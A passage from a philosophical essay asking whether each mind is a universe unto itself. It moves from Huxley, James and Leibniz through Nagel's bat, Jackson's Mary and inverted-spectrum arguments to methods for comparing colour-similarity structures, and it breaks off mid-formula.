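# Is each mind a universe unto itself? Private experience, private meaning and what minds can share

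## What does it mean to call a mind a universe unto itself?

Calling a mind a universe unto itself means that it is closed in some important way. This might mean that nobody else can have its experiences, that it lives in a world of its own making, or that other people cannot fully understand what it means by its words. Philosophers have argued over versions of the idea since at least the seventeenth century, and psychologists and novelists have taken it up too. A person can accept one version and reject the rest, and some of the confusion around the subject comes from arguing for one version and then claiming another.

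The best-known modern wording is Aldous Huxley's. In the spring of 1953, the English novelist took mescaline, the active ingredient of the peyote cactus, and Huxley (1954) described the experience in *The Doors of Perception*. Before turning to the drug's effects, he set out a difficulty he hoped it would ease. People act on one another all the time, he wrote, yet each of them suffers and enjoys alone. "We can pool information about experiences, but never the experiences themselves", and so every human group, from the family to the nation, is "a society of island universes". "Island universes" is an old astronomical term for galaxies, and The Marginalian's *Bridging the Island Universes of Our Experience* credits the idea to Thomas Wright, who published it in 1750.

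Huxley's claim is milder than the metaphor. He thought most minds are alike enough for people to infer what others are experiencing, or even to feel it with them. Someone who remembers a bereavement, for example, can condole with the newly bereaved. In his view, communication fails only where people lack a common stock of memories, as between the sane and the mad, or between an ordinary listener and Bach. He was fairly sure he would never know how it feels to be the boxer Joe Louis, but he hoped a drug might let him know from the inside what a visionary such as William Blake had been talking about.

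The experiment partly confirmed Huxley's expectations. He was a poor visualiser, and with his eyes shut he saw moving lights and coloured shapes but none of the landscapes and heroic figures he had expected. With his eyes open, looking at three flowers in a vase, he felt he understood for the first time exactly what the words "Beatific Vision" referred to. He may have been right, but he had no way to compare his experience with a mystic's, and a strong feeling of having understood is weak evidence that the two experiences matched.

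The American psychologist and philosopher William James had taken a stricter view in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He asked readers to imagine a lecture room full of people. Each person's thoughts, he argued, belong with that person's other thoughts, and no thought ever comes into direct sight of a thought in another mind. "Absolute insulation, irreducible pluralism, is the law," he wrote. Even if two people think the same thing at the same time and place, there are still two thoughts. James's insulation therefore concerns who owns a thought. It leaves open that your thought and mine are as alike as two copies of a book, and it gives no reason to deny that you cause thoughts in me whenever you speak.

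James offered little argument for the law because he expected everyone to recognise it, but he reported a complication. Lucie, a patient of the French psychologist Pierre Janet, had lost the feeling in one arm. While she talked to somebody else, her hand wrote answers to questions that Janet whispered, and the writer reported pinches that Lucie could not feel. James took such cases to show a second self, cut off at ordinary times from the first. If he was right, the barrier surrounds each personal consciousness rather than each human being. The evidence is shaky, though, because Janet's prompting may have shaped what he found. When he asked whether the writer should have a name, the hand wrote "No". It wrote "Adrienne" only after he pressed the point, and by his own account the second personality grew more distinct once it had a name.

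### Leibniz and the two clocks

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), the German philosopher and mathematician, separated the mind from the outside world more completely than either of them. He held that reality ultimately consists of substances without parts, which he called monads, and that a human soul is one of these. In *Monadology*, which he began in 1714, he argued that no created thing can alter a monad from outside. Outside forces can change a composite thing by moving its parts, but a monad has no parts to move, and qualities cannot pass from one substance to another. He concluded that monads "have no windows" and that every change in a monad, including every perception a person has, arises from that monad's own earlier states.

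The wording closest to "a universe unto itself" is in an earlier essay, the *New System* of 1695. Strickland (2006), in *The Shorter Leibniz Texts*, translates it as "Every mind is like a world apart, sufficient unto itself". Jonathan Bennett's freer modern version, *A New System of the nature and communication of substances* (2004), has "self-sufficient" instead. Both keep the word "like", which is worth noticing because Leibniz immediately adds that each mind expresses the universe. In the *Monadology*, he compares the many monads to views of one town, which looks like many towns when seen from different sides. His minds have no effect on each other, but they all represent the same universe.

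Leibniz therefore had to explain why the perceptions of different minds agree. Suppose two people watch a plate fall and both hear it break. On the ordinary view, the plate causes both perceptions. On Leibniz's view, neither the plate nor the other person affects either mind, and each mind's perceptions unfold by their own laws, so he needed another explanation for why both people hear the crash at the same moment.

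In a clarification of January 1696, Leibniz answered by comparing the soul and the body to two clocks that always agree, and he applied the same reasoning to all substances. The clocks could agree in three ways. They could influence each other, as Christiaan Huygens found with two pendulums on one piece of wood, which returned to swinging together even after he disturbed them. A workman could constantly correct them. Or a maker could build them so accurately that they never drift apart. Leibniz ruled out influence because he could not conceive of anything that might pass from one substance into another. The workman stands for occasionalism, the theory, then fashionable through Nicolas Malebranche, that God produces a sensation in the soul on the occasion of each relevant motion in the body. Leibniz objected that this uses a miracle to explain an everyday event. He accepted the third explanation,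 which he called pre-established harmony, in which God made every substance so that it would agree with all the others by following only its own laws.

God thus keeps minds in agreement, a role the ordinary view gives to light, sound and speech. Leibniz counted this as a merit, and even as a new proof of God's existence, since so many substances that never communicate could agree only through a common cause. The proof's weak premise is that they do agree. A windowless mind has only its own perceptions as evidence, and these would be the same if other minds' perceptions didn't match them or if there were no other minds. If one of Leibniz's other proofs of God's existence works, he can infer the harmony from God's wisdom, but he can't then also infer God from the harmony. The problem doesn't arise for a reader who accepts that substances can affect one another. In James's lecture room, each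 thought belongs to only one mind, but everyone still hears the lecturer.

So the three denied different things. Huxley denied that people can transfer their experiences to one another, James denied that two minds can own the same thought, and Leibniz denied that any created thing outside a mind can cause what happens in it.

### Experience, concept, conception, meaning and reference

An experience is what it is like for a subject to see, feel or undergo something, such as the pain of stubbing a toe. A concept is what a thinker uses to sort things and draw inferences about them, and a word can express it. Someone who has the concept of a shovel can tell shovels from rakes and infer that the shovel in the shed is for digging.

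Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the default position in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, internal states that stand for things. Ruth Millikan thinks at least some concepts are abilities to recognise the same thing again, and Christopher Peacocke thinks they are abstract objects that many people can grasp. The answer affects what it means to share a concept. If concepts are abstract objects, two people can grasp the same one, but if they are mental representations, each person has their own, and two people share a concept only if their representations are of the same kind.

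A conception is one person's understanding of a concept, and it may be partial or mistaken. In *On the explanatory value of the concept-conception distinction*, Lalumera (2013) takes her first example from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that people who defend rival principles of justice still share the concept of justice, because their principles have the same role of assigning basic rights and duties and settling who gets what from social cooperation.

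Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, imagined a patient with many true beliefs about his arthritis, for instance that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he cannot have it in his thigh. The patient drops the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. It is natural to say that he had the concept of arthritis all along but partly misunderstood it. If he had been using a concept of his own that covered thighs, his belief might well have been true, and the doctor would have had nothing to correct.

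Lalumera makes a similar point with a stranger example from Burge, in which a man suspects that sofas are works of art or religious artefacts and that the usual talk of sitting on them hides a delusion. The man picks out the same sofas as everyone else and proposes sensible experiments to test his theory. Telling him that he just uses the word differently would not end the argument, because he wants to show that other people are wrong about sofas.

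The distinction between concept and conception has critics. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), the philosopher W. V. Quine denied that there is any principled way to separate claims that define a concept from beliefs people merely happen to share about the things it covers. If he was right, nobody can say exactly where the concept stops and the conception starts. Bosworth argues in *What Even is the Concept / Conception Distinction in Political Philosophy?* that every attempt to find an entity that unites the many conceptions backfires. This objection seems strongest for words like "justice", where the people disagreeing recognise no authority that could settle the matter. In the arthritis case, the patient defers to his doctor, which gives "the same concept, wrongly understood" a fairly definite sense.

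The meaning of a word is, roughly, the concept it expresses, and its reference is the thing or kind of thing in the world that it is about. "Water" and "the liquid that covers two-thirds of the earth" refer to the same stuff but differ in meaning, since a small child can believe there is water in her cup without believing anything about oceans.

Reference can also vary while experience stays the same. In *Other Bodies*, Burge takes up Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but has a quite different chemistry. Adam on Earth and his double on Twin Earth know no chemistry. They have the same experiences and say the same words, but Adam's "water" refers to water and his double's refers to the other liquid. Burge concludes that their thoughts differ as well. One can accept the point about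 reference but doubt this further conclusion, which belongs to externalism about meaning, the view that meaning depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and community.

### Four theses and the gaps between them

With these terms in place, the claim that a mind is a universe unto itself comes apart into four.

- The private experience thesis is that only the subject can have, or directly know, its experiences.
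- The constructed world thesis is that each mind builds the world it perceives and does not simply receive it. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll held a view of this kind about animals.
- The private meaning thesis is that items which only one mind can know fix what that mind means. John Locke's account of words as signs of the speaker's own ideas is the usual starting point.
- The limited communication thesis is that one mind cannot convey to another some of what it thinks or feels.

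None of these claims entails the next. Suppose two strangers in a waiting room look at the same clock. Each has her own experience of seeing it, and neither can have the other's. This is true whether their minds construct the clock from sensory stimulation or simply perceive it. Getting from privacy to construction requires another premise, such as that people directly perceive only their own experiences.

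Constructing one's own world does not make meaning private either, because two people might construct their worlds in the same way. For example, two proofreaders may overlook the same missing letter because each has filled it in. Both see the same word, which is not on the page, and understand the same thing by it.

Private experience does not by itself make meaning private, either. Suppose that ripe tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to another. Both learned "red" from tomatoes and fire engines, both stop at the same traffic lights, and each will listen to the other when unsure whether a scarf is red. If "red" refers to the colour of those things, they may well mean the same by it. James noticed something similar within a single mind. The grass outside his window looked the same green to him in sun and in shade, although a painter would have to use dark brown for one part and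 bright yellow for another. He wrote that the sensations differ and that what we get twice is the same object. A defender of private meaning has to show that "red" names the sensation and not the colour of the tomato.

Finally, meaning could be private without limiting communication. Suppose a customer asks a greengrocer for sweet apples, and each man ties "sweet" to a taste that only he can know, which determines what he means by the word. The two tastes may still be exactly alike. If they are, the greengrocer has understood the customer's thought, though neither man could prove it. Communication fails in this case only if the hearer must check that the tastes match, which is a further claim.

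The reverse implications don't hold either. A woman may be unable to tell a childless friend what labour felt like, but this doesn't show that the meaning of "labour" is private, since a midwife without children can use the word correctly.

### Solipsism

People often confuse all this with solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists or, in a weaker form, that only one's own mind can be known to exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds* gives the example of a nuclear war's sole survivor, who could believe, truly, that his is the only mind left. He would not be a solipsist, because he understands what it would be for other minds to exist. A solipsist takes existence itself to mean his own existence and that of his mental states.

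Huxley, James and Leibniz all assumed that there are many minds. Huxley wrote of a society of islands, James of a room full of people, and Leibniz of a city of minds under God. The limited communication thesis even presupposes a second mind, since a message must fail to reach someone. The constructed world thesis comes closer to solipsism, but a mind that builds the world it perceives may use materials from outside, and other minds may be doing the same. Even the logician Christine Ladd-Franklin, who called herself a solipsist in a letter to Bertrand Russell, wrote that she was surprised to find no other solipsists.

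The private experience thesis lends some support to the weaker, sceptical form. If nobody can have another person's pain, our belief that someone else is in pain rests only on their words, behaviour and bodily likeness to us. Philosophers call the task of justifying that belief the problem of other minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* notes that there are many proposed solutions and that none can plausibly claim majority support. But the lack of an agreed justification for believing in other minds is not a reason to think that there are none.

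## In what sense is experience private?

A man with toothache who calls his pain private may mean any of three things. He may mean that nobody else can have it (ownership), that only he knows about it directly, while his dentist has to go by his winces and answers (access), or that he can't get across to anyone what it is like (incommunicability). The private experience thesis covers ownership and access, and incommunicability is one form of the limited communication thesis.

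Privacy of ownership, privacy of access and incommunicability need separate tests. A dentist who has had toothache may know quite well what her patient is going through, although she can't have his pain. The case for privacy of access is the strongest, though this privacy seems to depend on how human brains happen to be built. Privacy of ownership depends largely on how we count experiences. Experiences are only partly incommunicable, and this separates people who have had an experience from people who haven't, rather than each mind from every other.

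### Ownership and the Hogan twins

Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), doubted that "another person can't have my pains" describes a barrier. He compared the remark that sensations are private with the remark that one plays patience by oneself, which explains the game rather than a limitation of the players. He also asked what counts as the same pain. Two people whose pains feel alike have the same pain in an ordinary sense. Someone who insists that there must still be two pains, because there are two people, is only showing that he counts pains by their owners. Wittgenstein even allowed that conjoined twins might feel pain in the same place.

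P. F. Strawson made the counting rule explicit in *Individuals* (1959). He argued that we identify a particular experience by identifying the person who has it, so nobody else could have had that very experience. Nobody else can sneeze your sneezes either, but this doesn't isolate you from other people. James's law that no two minds own the same thought may be true simply because we count thoughts by their owners.

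We could count pains in other ways, though. If a pain is an event in a brain, we could count those events, and whether two people could ever share one would then be a factual question.

The American philosopher William Hirstein (2008), in *Mindmelding*, argued that they could. He wanted to defend materialism, the view that mental states are physical, against the argument that no physical state is private, every conscious state is private, and so no conscious state is physical. He denied that conscious states are private. In his account, conscious perceptions occur mainly towards the back of the brain, in the temporal and parietal lobes, while planning, attention and decision occur in the prefrontal lobes behind the forehead. He calls the latter executive processes and holds them largely responsible for our sense of self. Bundles of nerve fibres connect the two regions. Surgeons might branch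 the fibres from one man's perceptual areas and connect them to a woman's prefrontal lobes. She would then experience his perceptions themselves, not copies of them. She might even discover that he sees colours differently from her. Hirstein notes in his later book, also called *Mindmelding* (2012), that the man's correct use of colour words would have hidden this difference.

Nobody had tried this on people or animals, as far as Hirstein knew, and it might fail even if the surgery succeeded. Because the fibres carry signals both ways, the woman's attention and expectations might change how the perception feels, and she would then have a new experience made partly out of his. Hirstein suggested blocking the signals from one person's frontal lobes, but this helps only if the perception feels the same without them. He also conceded that nobody could have another person's whole conscious state,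 including its executive processes, without becoming that person.

Something similar may already have happened without surgery. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in British Columbia in October 2006, are conjoined twins joined at the skull, and brain images appear to show a thin band of tissue linking one girl's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays most signals from the senses to the rest of the brain. If signals cross the band, each girl might feel what happens to her sister's body.

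The evidence that they do is suggestive but poorly documented. *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (Dominus, 2011), a magazine report for the New York Times, describes a test that the twins' neurosurgeon ran when they were two. He covered Krista's eyes, glued electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light into Tatiana's eyes. The electrodes picked up a strong response from the back of Krista's brain, where the visual areas lie, and the test also worked with the roles reversed. He didn't publish the results. Some neuroscientists think the method is too imprecise to show which part of the brain responded, though most would accept that any response suggests a connection.

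Dominus spent five days with the family when the twins were four. She heard one girl name a toy that only her sister could see, and saw one point, without looking, to where someone was touching the other. At other times the girls failed. When their neurologist gave Tatiana a toy turkey that Krista couldn't see and asked Krista what it was, Krista answered "Robin?" The neurologist thought this extraordinary, but one near miss is hard to interpret without knowing how often a four-year-old would guess a bird anyway. David Carmel, a cognitive neuroscientist, suggested that even the right answers might come from tiny movements that one girl makes and the other feels, which would need no link between their brains.

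Nine years later, the philosopher Tom Cochrane (2020), in *A case of shared consciousness*, still found no thorough first-hand report in the academic literature. He relied mostly on newspaper articles and television documentaries, which tend to pick out striking moments. Even the favourite family anecdote varies between accounts. Dominus reports that Krista likes ketchup and that Tatiana once tried to scrape it off her own tongue when she wasn't eating any. In Cochrane's account, Tatiana enjoys ketchup and Krista tries to stop her. The girls' tastes may have changed, or somebody may have mixed them up.

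Two incidents in a 2017 documentary concern pain more directly. The twins howled at exactly the same moment during a headache, and when an interviewer asked who gets the headache, Tatiana said "both of us". Another time, they fell while sledging and Tatiana hurt her buttock. Krista cried too, and said afterwards that she had felt it but it hadn't hurt her.

Even if better studies confirmed all this, they would not settle whether the twins ever share one pain or have two pains that match. A signal from Krista's arm might split before either girl feels anything, then produce a separate experience in each brain. The neurosurgeon thinks something like this happens in the strobe test, with the visual signal dividing at the thalamus and going on to each girl's visual cortex. In *Mindmelding*, an Oxford University Press blog post about the twins, Hirstein accepted that if the split comes so early,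 they have two very similar experiences and share none. Alternatively, Krista might feel the pain first, and her brain might then trigger a replica of it in Tatiana's. Cochrane argues that no available test could rule out these possibilities, because a good enough replica would lead to the same words, the same behaviour and much the same brain activity. A decisive test would try to change how the pain feels to one girl without changing it for the other, which is beyond current neuroscience and would be too invasive.

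Cochrane nevertheless thinks the twins probably share some pain. Neuroscientists have found no single place in the brain where everything comes together and becomes conscious, and he infers that each element of an experience occurs where the brain processes it. Important stages of pain processing take place in the thalamus or before signals reach it. When Tatiana feels an injury to Krista's arm, she is drawing on processing that Krista's brain has already done, and Cochrane sees no reason to think that Tatiana's brain repeats it. If it doesn't, there would be one element of pain, which both girls feel.

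The weak point is the move from shared processing to shared feeling. On several theories of consciousness, activity in the thalamus becomes conscious only through exchanges with later stages of processing, and each girl has her own later stages. Cochrane replies that these later stages may make the pain conscious without containing it. But he admits that sharing is impossible if consciousness consists entirely in integrating information across a whole brain, and nobody has ruled that out. The twins' case therefore doesn't refute private ownership, but it does make it hard to regard as obvious, because anyone who says there must be two pains because there are two girls is again counting pains by owner.

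### Access and other minds

How anyone knows about a pain is a separate question from who owns it. A man with toothache doesn't work out that his tooth hurts by watching himself wince. But the American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974) remarked in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* that we can be mistaken about our own experiences. A nervous dental patient, for example, may take the pressure of the drill for pain. Private access requires only that the man has a way of knowing about his pain that nobody else has.

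Everyone else faces the problem of other minds. The traditional solution is the argument from analogy, which John Stuart Mill put forward in 1865. Mill knew from his own case that changes in his body caused feelings and that these feelings caused outward behaviour. In other people he could observe the bodily changes and the behaviour, and he inferred the feelings in between.

The standard objection is that Mill was generalising from one case, his own. Finding a piano in one house is poor grounds for believing that every house on the street has one, and Mill couldn't observe any other mind to check. One case can be enough, however, when we understand why it turned out as it did. Someone who takes a clock apart learns a good deal about other clocks from the same factory. Human beings have similar nervous systems and a common ancestry, so they seem more like the clocks than the houses. The comparison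 isn't perfect, because nobody yet knows which features of a nervous system give rise to experience.

Other philosophers prefer an inference to the best explanation, which doesn't generalize from one's own mind. Suppose a carpenter hits his thumb, swears, holds it under the cold tap and complains that it throbs when he lowers his hand. The hypothesis that he is in pain explains his behavior and predicts that he will be more careful with the next nail. Scientists believe in electrons, which they can't see either, for the same sort of reason.

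But a rival hypothesis, that the carpenter's brain produces all this behaviour and he feels nothing, fits the facts equally well. Nagel thought that we could describe a robot's inner workings in the same functional terms as a person's even if it experienced nothing, though he allowed that such robots might be impossible. Watching the carpenter for longer won't settle the matter. But each of us knows that the workings of our own brain come with experience, and it would be strange if the carpenter's were different. The inference to the best explanation therefore seems to need some support from the argument from analogy. Together they give us good reason to believe that the carpenter is in pain, but they don't prove it.

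Some philosophers have worried that a person who learnt what pain is from his own pains couldn't make sense of a pain he doesn't feel. Nagel traces this worry to a confusion between two kinds of imagining. We imagine a fire engine by putting ourselves in a state like seeing one, but we imagine a pain sympathetically by putting ourselves in a state like the pain itself. Someone who mistakes the second kind for the first will think that any pain he imagines must be his own, and will conclude that he can't conceive of anyone else's. Nagel regards this confusion as a source of solipsism.

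There is still a difference between the carpenter and the people watching him, but it may come only from how their brains are wired. If Tatiana's brain receives even a copy of Krista's headache, she can learn of it without watching or listening to her sister. Hirstein would call this indirect knowledge, since a copy may be inaccurate. That is a fair objection, but Tatiana would still have a route to her sister's pain that the rest of us lack.

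In *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel imagines intelligent, squid-like aliens whose detached limbs swim about while exchanging light signals with the rest of the body. Each alien's thoughts are private only because its signals have their own wave pattern, and some of the aliens have begun to experiment with signals that others can pick up. Human privacy may be equally accidental, a result of our nerves stopping at our skin.

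### Bats, Mary and what words can convey

Even if other people can know that someone is having an experience, they may be unable to learn what it is like. Nagel's essay is the usual starting point for this idea. He chose bats because they are close enough to us that few people doubt they have experiences, yet they perceive the world mainly by echolocation, sending out high-pitched cries and detecting the echoes.

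1. Bats have experiences, so there is something it is like to be a bat.
2. Echolocation works unlike any human sense, and there is no reason to suppose that it feels like anything we can experience or imagine.
3. To understand fully what an experience is like, one has to take up the point of view of the creature that has it.
4. Human imagination has only human experience to draw on, and no adding, subtracting or combining will turn that into a bat's point of view.
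5. So human beings can have at most a sketchy understanding of what it is like to be a bat.

Nagel says that picturing oneself hanging upside down in an attic doesn't help, because it shows only what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat. The fourth step is the most open to doubt, and Nagel had some doubts about it himself. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and anyone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine, very roughly, a bat's far finer sonar. In a later commentary, Nagel complained that a critic had misread him as believing that a bat's experience is completely unknowable.

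Nagel's argument supports the idea of closed minds less than its fame suggests. He says he is not discussing the privacy of an experience to its possessor. He uses "point of view" to mean a type that many individuals can share, and he thinks one person can often say correctly what another's experience is like. The more alike two people are, the better they can do this. Nagel thinks the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth is inaccessible to him, but two people with toothache should have little trouble understanding each other's pain. This is close to Huxley's view that understanding fails where people lack shared experience.

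Nagel mainly challenged the hope of explaining experience in physical terms. A Martian who couldn't see could still learn what lightning is, because understanding the physical facts about lightning doesn't require a particular point of view. But if only creatures of the right type can understand the facts about an experience, it is hard to see how those could be physical facts. Nagel concluded that nobody yet understands how physicalism, the view that everything is physical, could be true, but he thought it would be a mistake to conclude that it is false.

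The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson did draw that conclusion, in "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982). He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about colour vision from black-and-white books and television. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.

1. Before leaving the room, Mary knows all the physical facts about human colour vision.
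2. When she sees the tomato, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. So there was a fact about human colour vision that she didn't know.
4. So the physical facts are not all the facts, and physicalism is false.

Jackson later explained that Mary learns something about other people as well as herself. She realises that the people she had studied for years were having experiences with a character she knew nothing about. Jackson eventually rejected his own argument, but other philosophers still defend it.

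Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued that Mary gains abilities rather than knowledge of a fact. In their view, knowing what it is like to see red means being able to remember, imagine and recognise the experience. Mary's books couldn't give her these abilities, just as a book can't give anyone the ability to ride a bicycle, but on this view that doesn't show that experience involves a private fact. Lewis allowed that sufficiently precise brain surgery could give her the same abilities without her ever having seen red.

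However, a person can have the knowledge without the abilities. Michael Tye has pointed out that people can see many more shades than they can remember. A woman looking at one exact shade of red on a paint card seems to know what it is like to see it, even if she couldn't imagine it or pick it out an hour later.

Another reply, which Brian Loar developed in 1990, is that Mary comes to know an old fact through a new concept. She already knew that people who look at tomatoes are in a certain brain state. Once she has been in that state herself, she can think of it by how it feels, using what philosophers call a phenomenal concept. Similarly, someone might know that a glass contains water without knowing that it contains H<sub>2</sub>O. Critics answer that a person who discovers that two concepts refer to the same thing usually learns a further fact. When astronomers found that the morning star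 is the evening star, for example, they learned that one planet appears at both times of day. Defenders of the reply have to explain why Mary learns no such further fact.

In "Quining Qualia" (1988), Daniel Dennett rejected the debate's assumption that experiences have qualia. He took philosophers to mean by "qualia" properties of experience that are ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly known, and he argued that there are none. In one of his examples, two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, no longer enjoy the brand they used to love. Chase says it tastes the same but he has stopped liking that taste. Sanborn says the taste itself has changed for him. Dennett argued that neither man can tell by introspection whether he is right, because his memory of the old taste may have changed too. Outside tests of their palates and memories might give better evidence.

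Dennett also thought people underestimate how much Mary would know. If her captors showed her a blue banana, she would notice the trick at once, because she would already have worked out exactly how yellow and blue would affect her.

The coffee tasters show that introspection is an unreliable way to tell whether an experience has changed over the years, so private access is less authoritative than people tend to assume, but they don't show that the tasters have no experience of the coffee's taste now. Even if Mary recognises the blue banana by her reactions to it, she may still be surprised by how blue looks. Hirstein objects to Dennett's confidence that interviews and outside observation can tell us all we need to know about conscious states. He says that anyone who has tried to describe a dream knows how inadequate a verbal report can be.

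The ability reply and the phenomenal concepts reply disagree about what Mary gains, but on both, a glance at a tomato gives her something her books did not. If a friend later tells her on the phone that his new car is tomato red, she will have a fair idea of how it looks to him, provided that her colour experience is like his. Words alone are therefore not always enough to convey an experience, but people can often get past this limit by having the experience themselves.

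Nagel thought language could also do more than it does now. At the end of his essay he proposed an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences, at least in part, in terms that creatures incapable of having them could understand without relying on empathy or imagination. He suggested trying to explain sight to a person blind from birth. Loose comparisons, such as saying that red is like the sound of a trumpet, would be of little use, but he thought the structure of perception might be easier to describe. A blind person can learn, for example, that orange looks more like red than like green. Tümkaya's *A Novel Reading of Thomas Nagel's “Challenge” to Physicalism* treats the proposal as central to Nagel's thought and as a way to bring consciousness into science by revising our ordinary picture of ourselves. In the later commentary, Nagel said discoveries about the experiences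 of bats were the kind of result he had in mind. He never expected such descriptions to capture everything, and he thought anyone explaining sight to a blind person would reach "a blank wall eventually".

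## Can we tell whether two minds have the same experiences?

Two sighted people could see colours differently and talk about them all their lives without suspecting it. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke imagined two men whose eyes differ in structure, so that violets look to one man the way marigolds look to the other, and vice versa. Both men learned to call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow", so they name and sort flowers in the same way. Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference, because "one Man's Mind could not pass into another Man's Body".

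The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* credits Locke with the first explicit case of what philosophers now call the inverted spectrum. Malebranche had come close in the 1670s, in a passage about people who see as blue what others call green, which the encyclopedia's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* quotes. Locke wanted to show that even if a violet's colour looked different to two men, neither man's idea of it would be false, since each could use his own idea to tell violets from marigolds. He wasn't trying to raise doubts about other minds, and he thought different people's sensations were mostly very alike, though he didn't give his reasons.

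Locke's two men would name flowers the same way even if they saw colours differently. Asking them how similar various colours look is a better test, because most ways of swapping colours would change the pattern of similarities and differences, or similarity structure. Researchers have compared these structures across hundreds of people and found that they match well between groups with ordinary colour vision. But similarity ratings can't tell us whether people with the same structure must also have the same experiences.

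### Schlick, Carnap and the map without names

Moritz Schlick, the German philosopher around whom the Vienna Circle formed in the 1920s, accepted that people can't convey the content of their experiences, but he thought knowledge did not require that content. *Erkenntnistheoretische Schriften 1926–1936*, an edition of his writings, traces this view to a 1926 essay, in which he held that people can express and know only the structures of experience. For example, if a man tells his wife on the phone that the new curtains are an orange nearer to red than to yellow, she can find that place among her own colours, whatever those are like. She can then buy matching cushions, even though he can't tell her what the orange is like to him.

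The German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz had earlier proposed a similar idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moritz Schlick*, he treated sensations as signs that don't resemble their causes, although regularities among the signs reflect regularities among the causes. Livingston (2009) argues in *Husserl and Schlick on the Logical Form of Experience* that the Vienna Circle's structural account of meaning ran into deep problems over experience. The account was attractive because, as Livingston explains, a purely structural description would have let the Circle discuss experience without referring to anything private.

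Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Circle, showed how much we can identify from structure alone. In *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), he imagined an unlabelled railway map of Europe and Asia, so distorted that only the connections between stations are accurate. Someone who knew the real network could still name the stations by finding the junction where the most lines meet and working outwards. If two stations had exactly the same place in the network, other facts, such as the roads between towns, might distinguish them. If no fact known to science could, Carnap held that there was no objective difference between them, even if a traveller could be at one and not the other.

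On this view, science can describe an experience of red only by its relations to other experiences. Locke's swap of the experiences of violet and marigold would be undetectable only if the two could trade places without changing any of those relations.

### When could a swap go unnoticed?

The American psychologist Stephen Palmer turned this idea into a test in 1999. Let d(x, y) be how different colours x and y look, and let f be a swap that gives a person the experience f(x) where other people have x. Her ratings of likeness will be the same as everyone else's only if, for every pair of colours,

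d(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y).

Suppose people see only four colours, and that red, yellow, green and blue sit in that order at the corners of a square. Neighbouring colours have a dissimilarity of 1 and opposite colours 1.5. Of the 24 ways to arrange the four colours, eight preserve every dissimilarity. One leaves every colour in place. Three exchange red with green, blue with yellow, or both pairs. Two rotate the square by a quarter turn, one in each direction. The last two exchange red with yellow and green with blue, or red with blue and yellow with green. A person whose colour experiences were rearranged in any of the other seven ways would give the same dissimilarity ratings as someone whose colours were all in place.

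If yellow and green are slightly more alike, with a dissimilarity of 0.8, a woman whose red and green are exchanged will rate a tomato and a lemon 0.8 apart, because they look to her as a leaf and a lemon look to others. Everyone else will rate them 1 apart. Only two mappings still preserve every dissimilarity. One leaves every color unchanged, and the other exchanges yellow with green and red with blue. If red and yellow are also a little more alike, say 0.9 apart, that exchange becomes detectable too.

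Human colours are less regular than the square. In the Munsell system, a standard arrangement of colours by hue, lightness and vividness, the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues. We could therefore detect Locke's swap if it exchanged every hue with its opposite, because a person with the swap would judge the most vivid shades she calls "blue" to be lighter than the most vivid shades she calls "yellow". Exchanging red and green would change the ratings too. The Munsell hue circle has five equally spaced main hues, with purple between blue and red, so red is two steps from blue and green is only one.

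Palmer identified three swaps that avoid the problem with light yellows. One reverses red and green, another reverses both blue and yellow and black and white, and the third reverses all three pairs. But other irregularities in human colour vision leave each of these swaps open to challenge. Dark yellow is brown, which looks like a different colour, while dark blue still looks blue. Pale bluish red is pink, which seems unlike the vivid version, while pale greenish yellow still looks much like vivid greenish yellow.

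Philosophers have cared about undetectable swaps mainly because of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal relations to stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. If two people could function identically and still see different colours, functionalism would be false. According to PhilPapers' *The Inverted Spectrum*, the argument assumes that at least one of our senses, usually colour vision, has an axis of symmetry.

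Sydney Shoemaker and Ned Block argued that the symmetrical colour space needn't be ours. Shoemaker suggested a person who sees only black, white and grey, whose light and dark shades could be reversed. Block pointed out that creatures with a more regular colour space than ours would refute functionalism even if no human spectrum can be inverted. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon replied that every possible space of sensory qualities must be asymmetrical. This is a strong claim, since the four-colour square looks like a consistent description of a very simple visual system.

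Even if they are right, asymmetry rules out only a reshuffling of the same experiences. A person's colour experiences could still all be unlike ours but have the same relations to one another, as a tune keeps its intervals in another key. Behaviour can show whether two people's experiences have the same structure, but not whether the experiences themselves are the same, a limit Palmer called the isomorphism constraint.

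### Comparing people without colour names

Comparing two people's similarity structures by checking whether they rate the same pairs of colours alike assumes from the start that one person's experience of a red patch corresponds to the other's experience of the same patch, which is what Locke questioned. Masafumi Oizumi, who helped develop a different method, explains in a University of Tokyo press release that people's experiences of colours have to be separated from their words for them.

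His team's study, by Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), *Is my "red" your "red"?*, removes the labels from both sets of ratings and looks for the best way to fit one structure onto the other. The method, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, works as follows. D<sub>ij</sub> is the dissimilarity between colours i and j for one group of people, and D′<sub>kl</sub> is the dissimilarity between colours k and l for another group. G<sub>ik</sub> is how much of the first group's colour i the method pairs with the second group's colour k. Every colour has the same total weight, and all of it must go somewhere. A computer looks for the G that makes this sum smallest:

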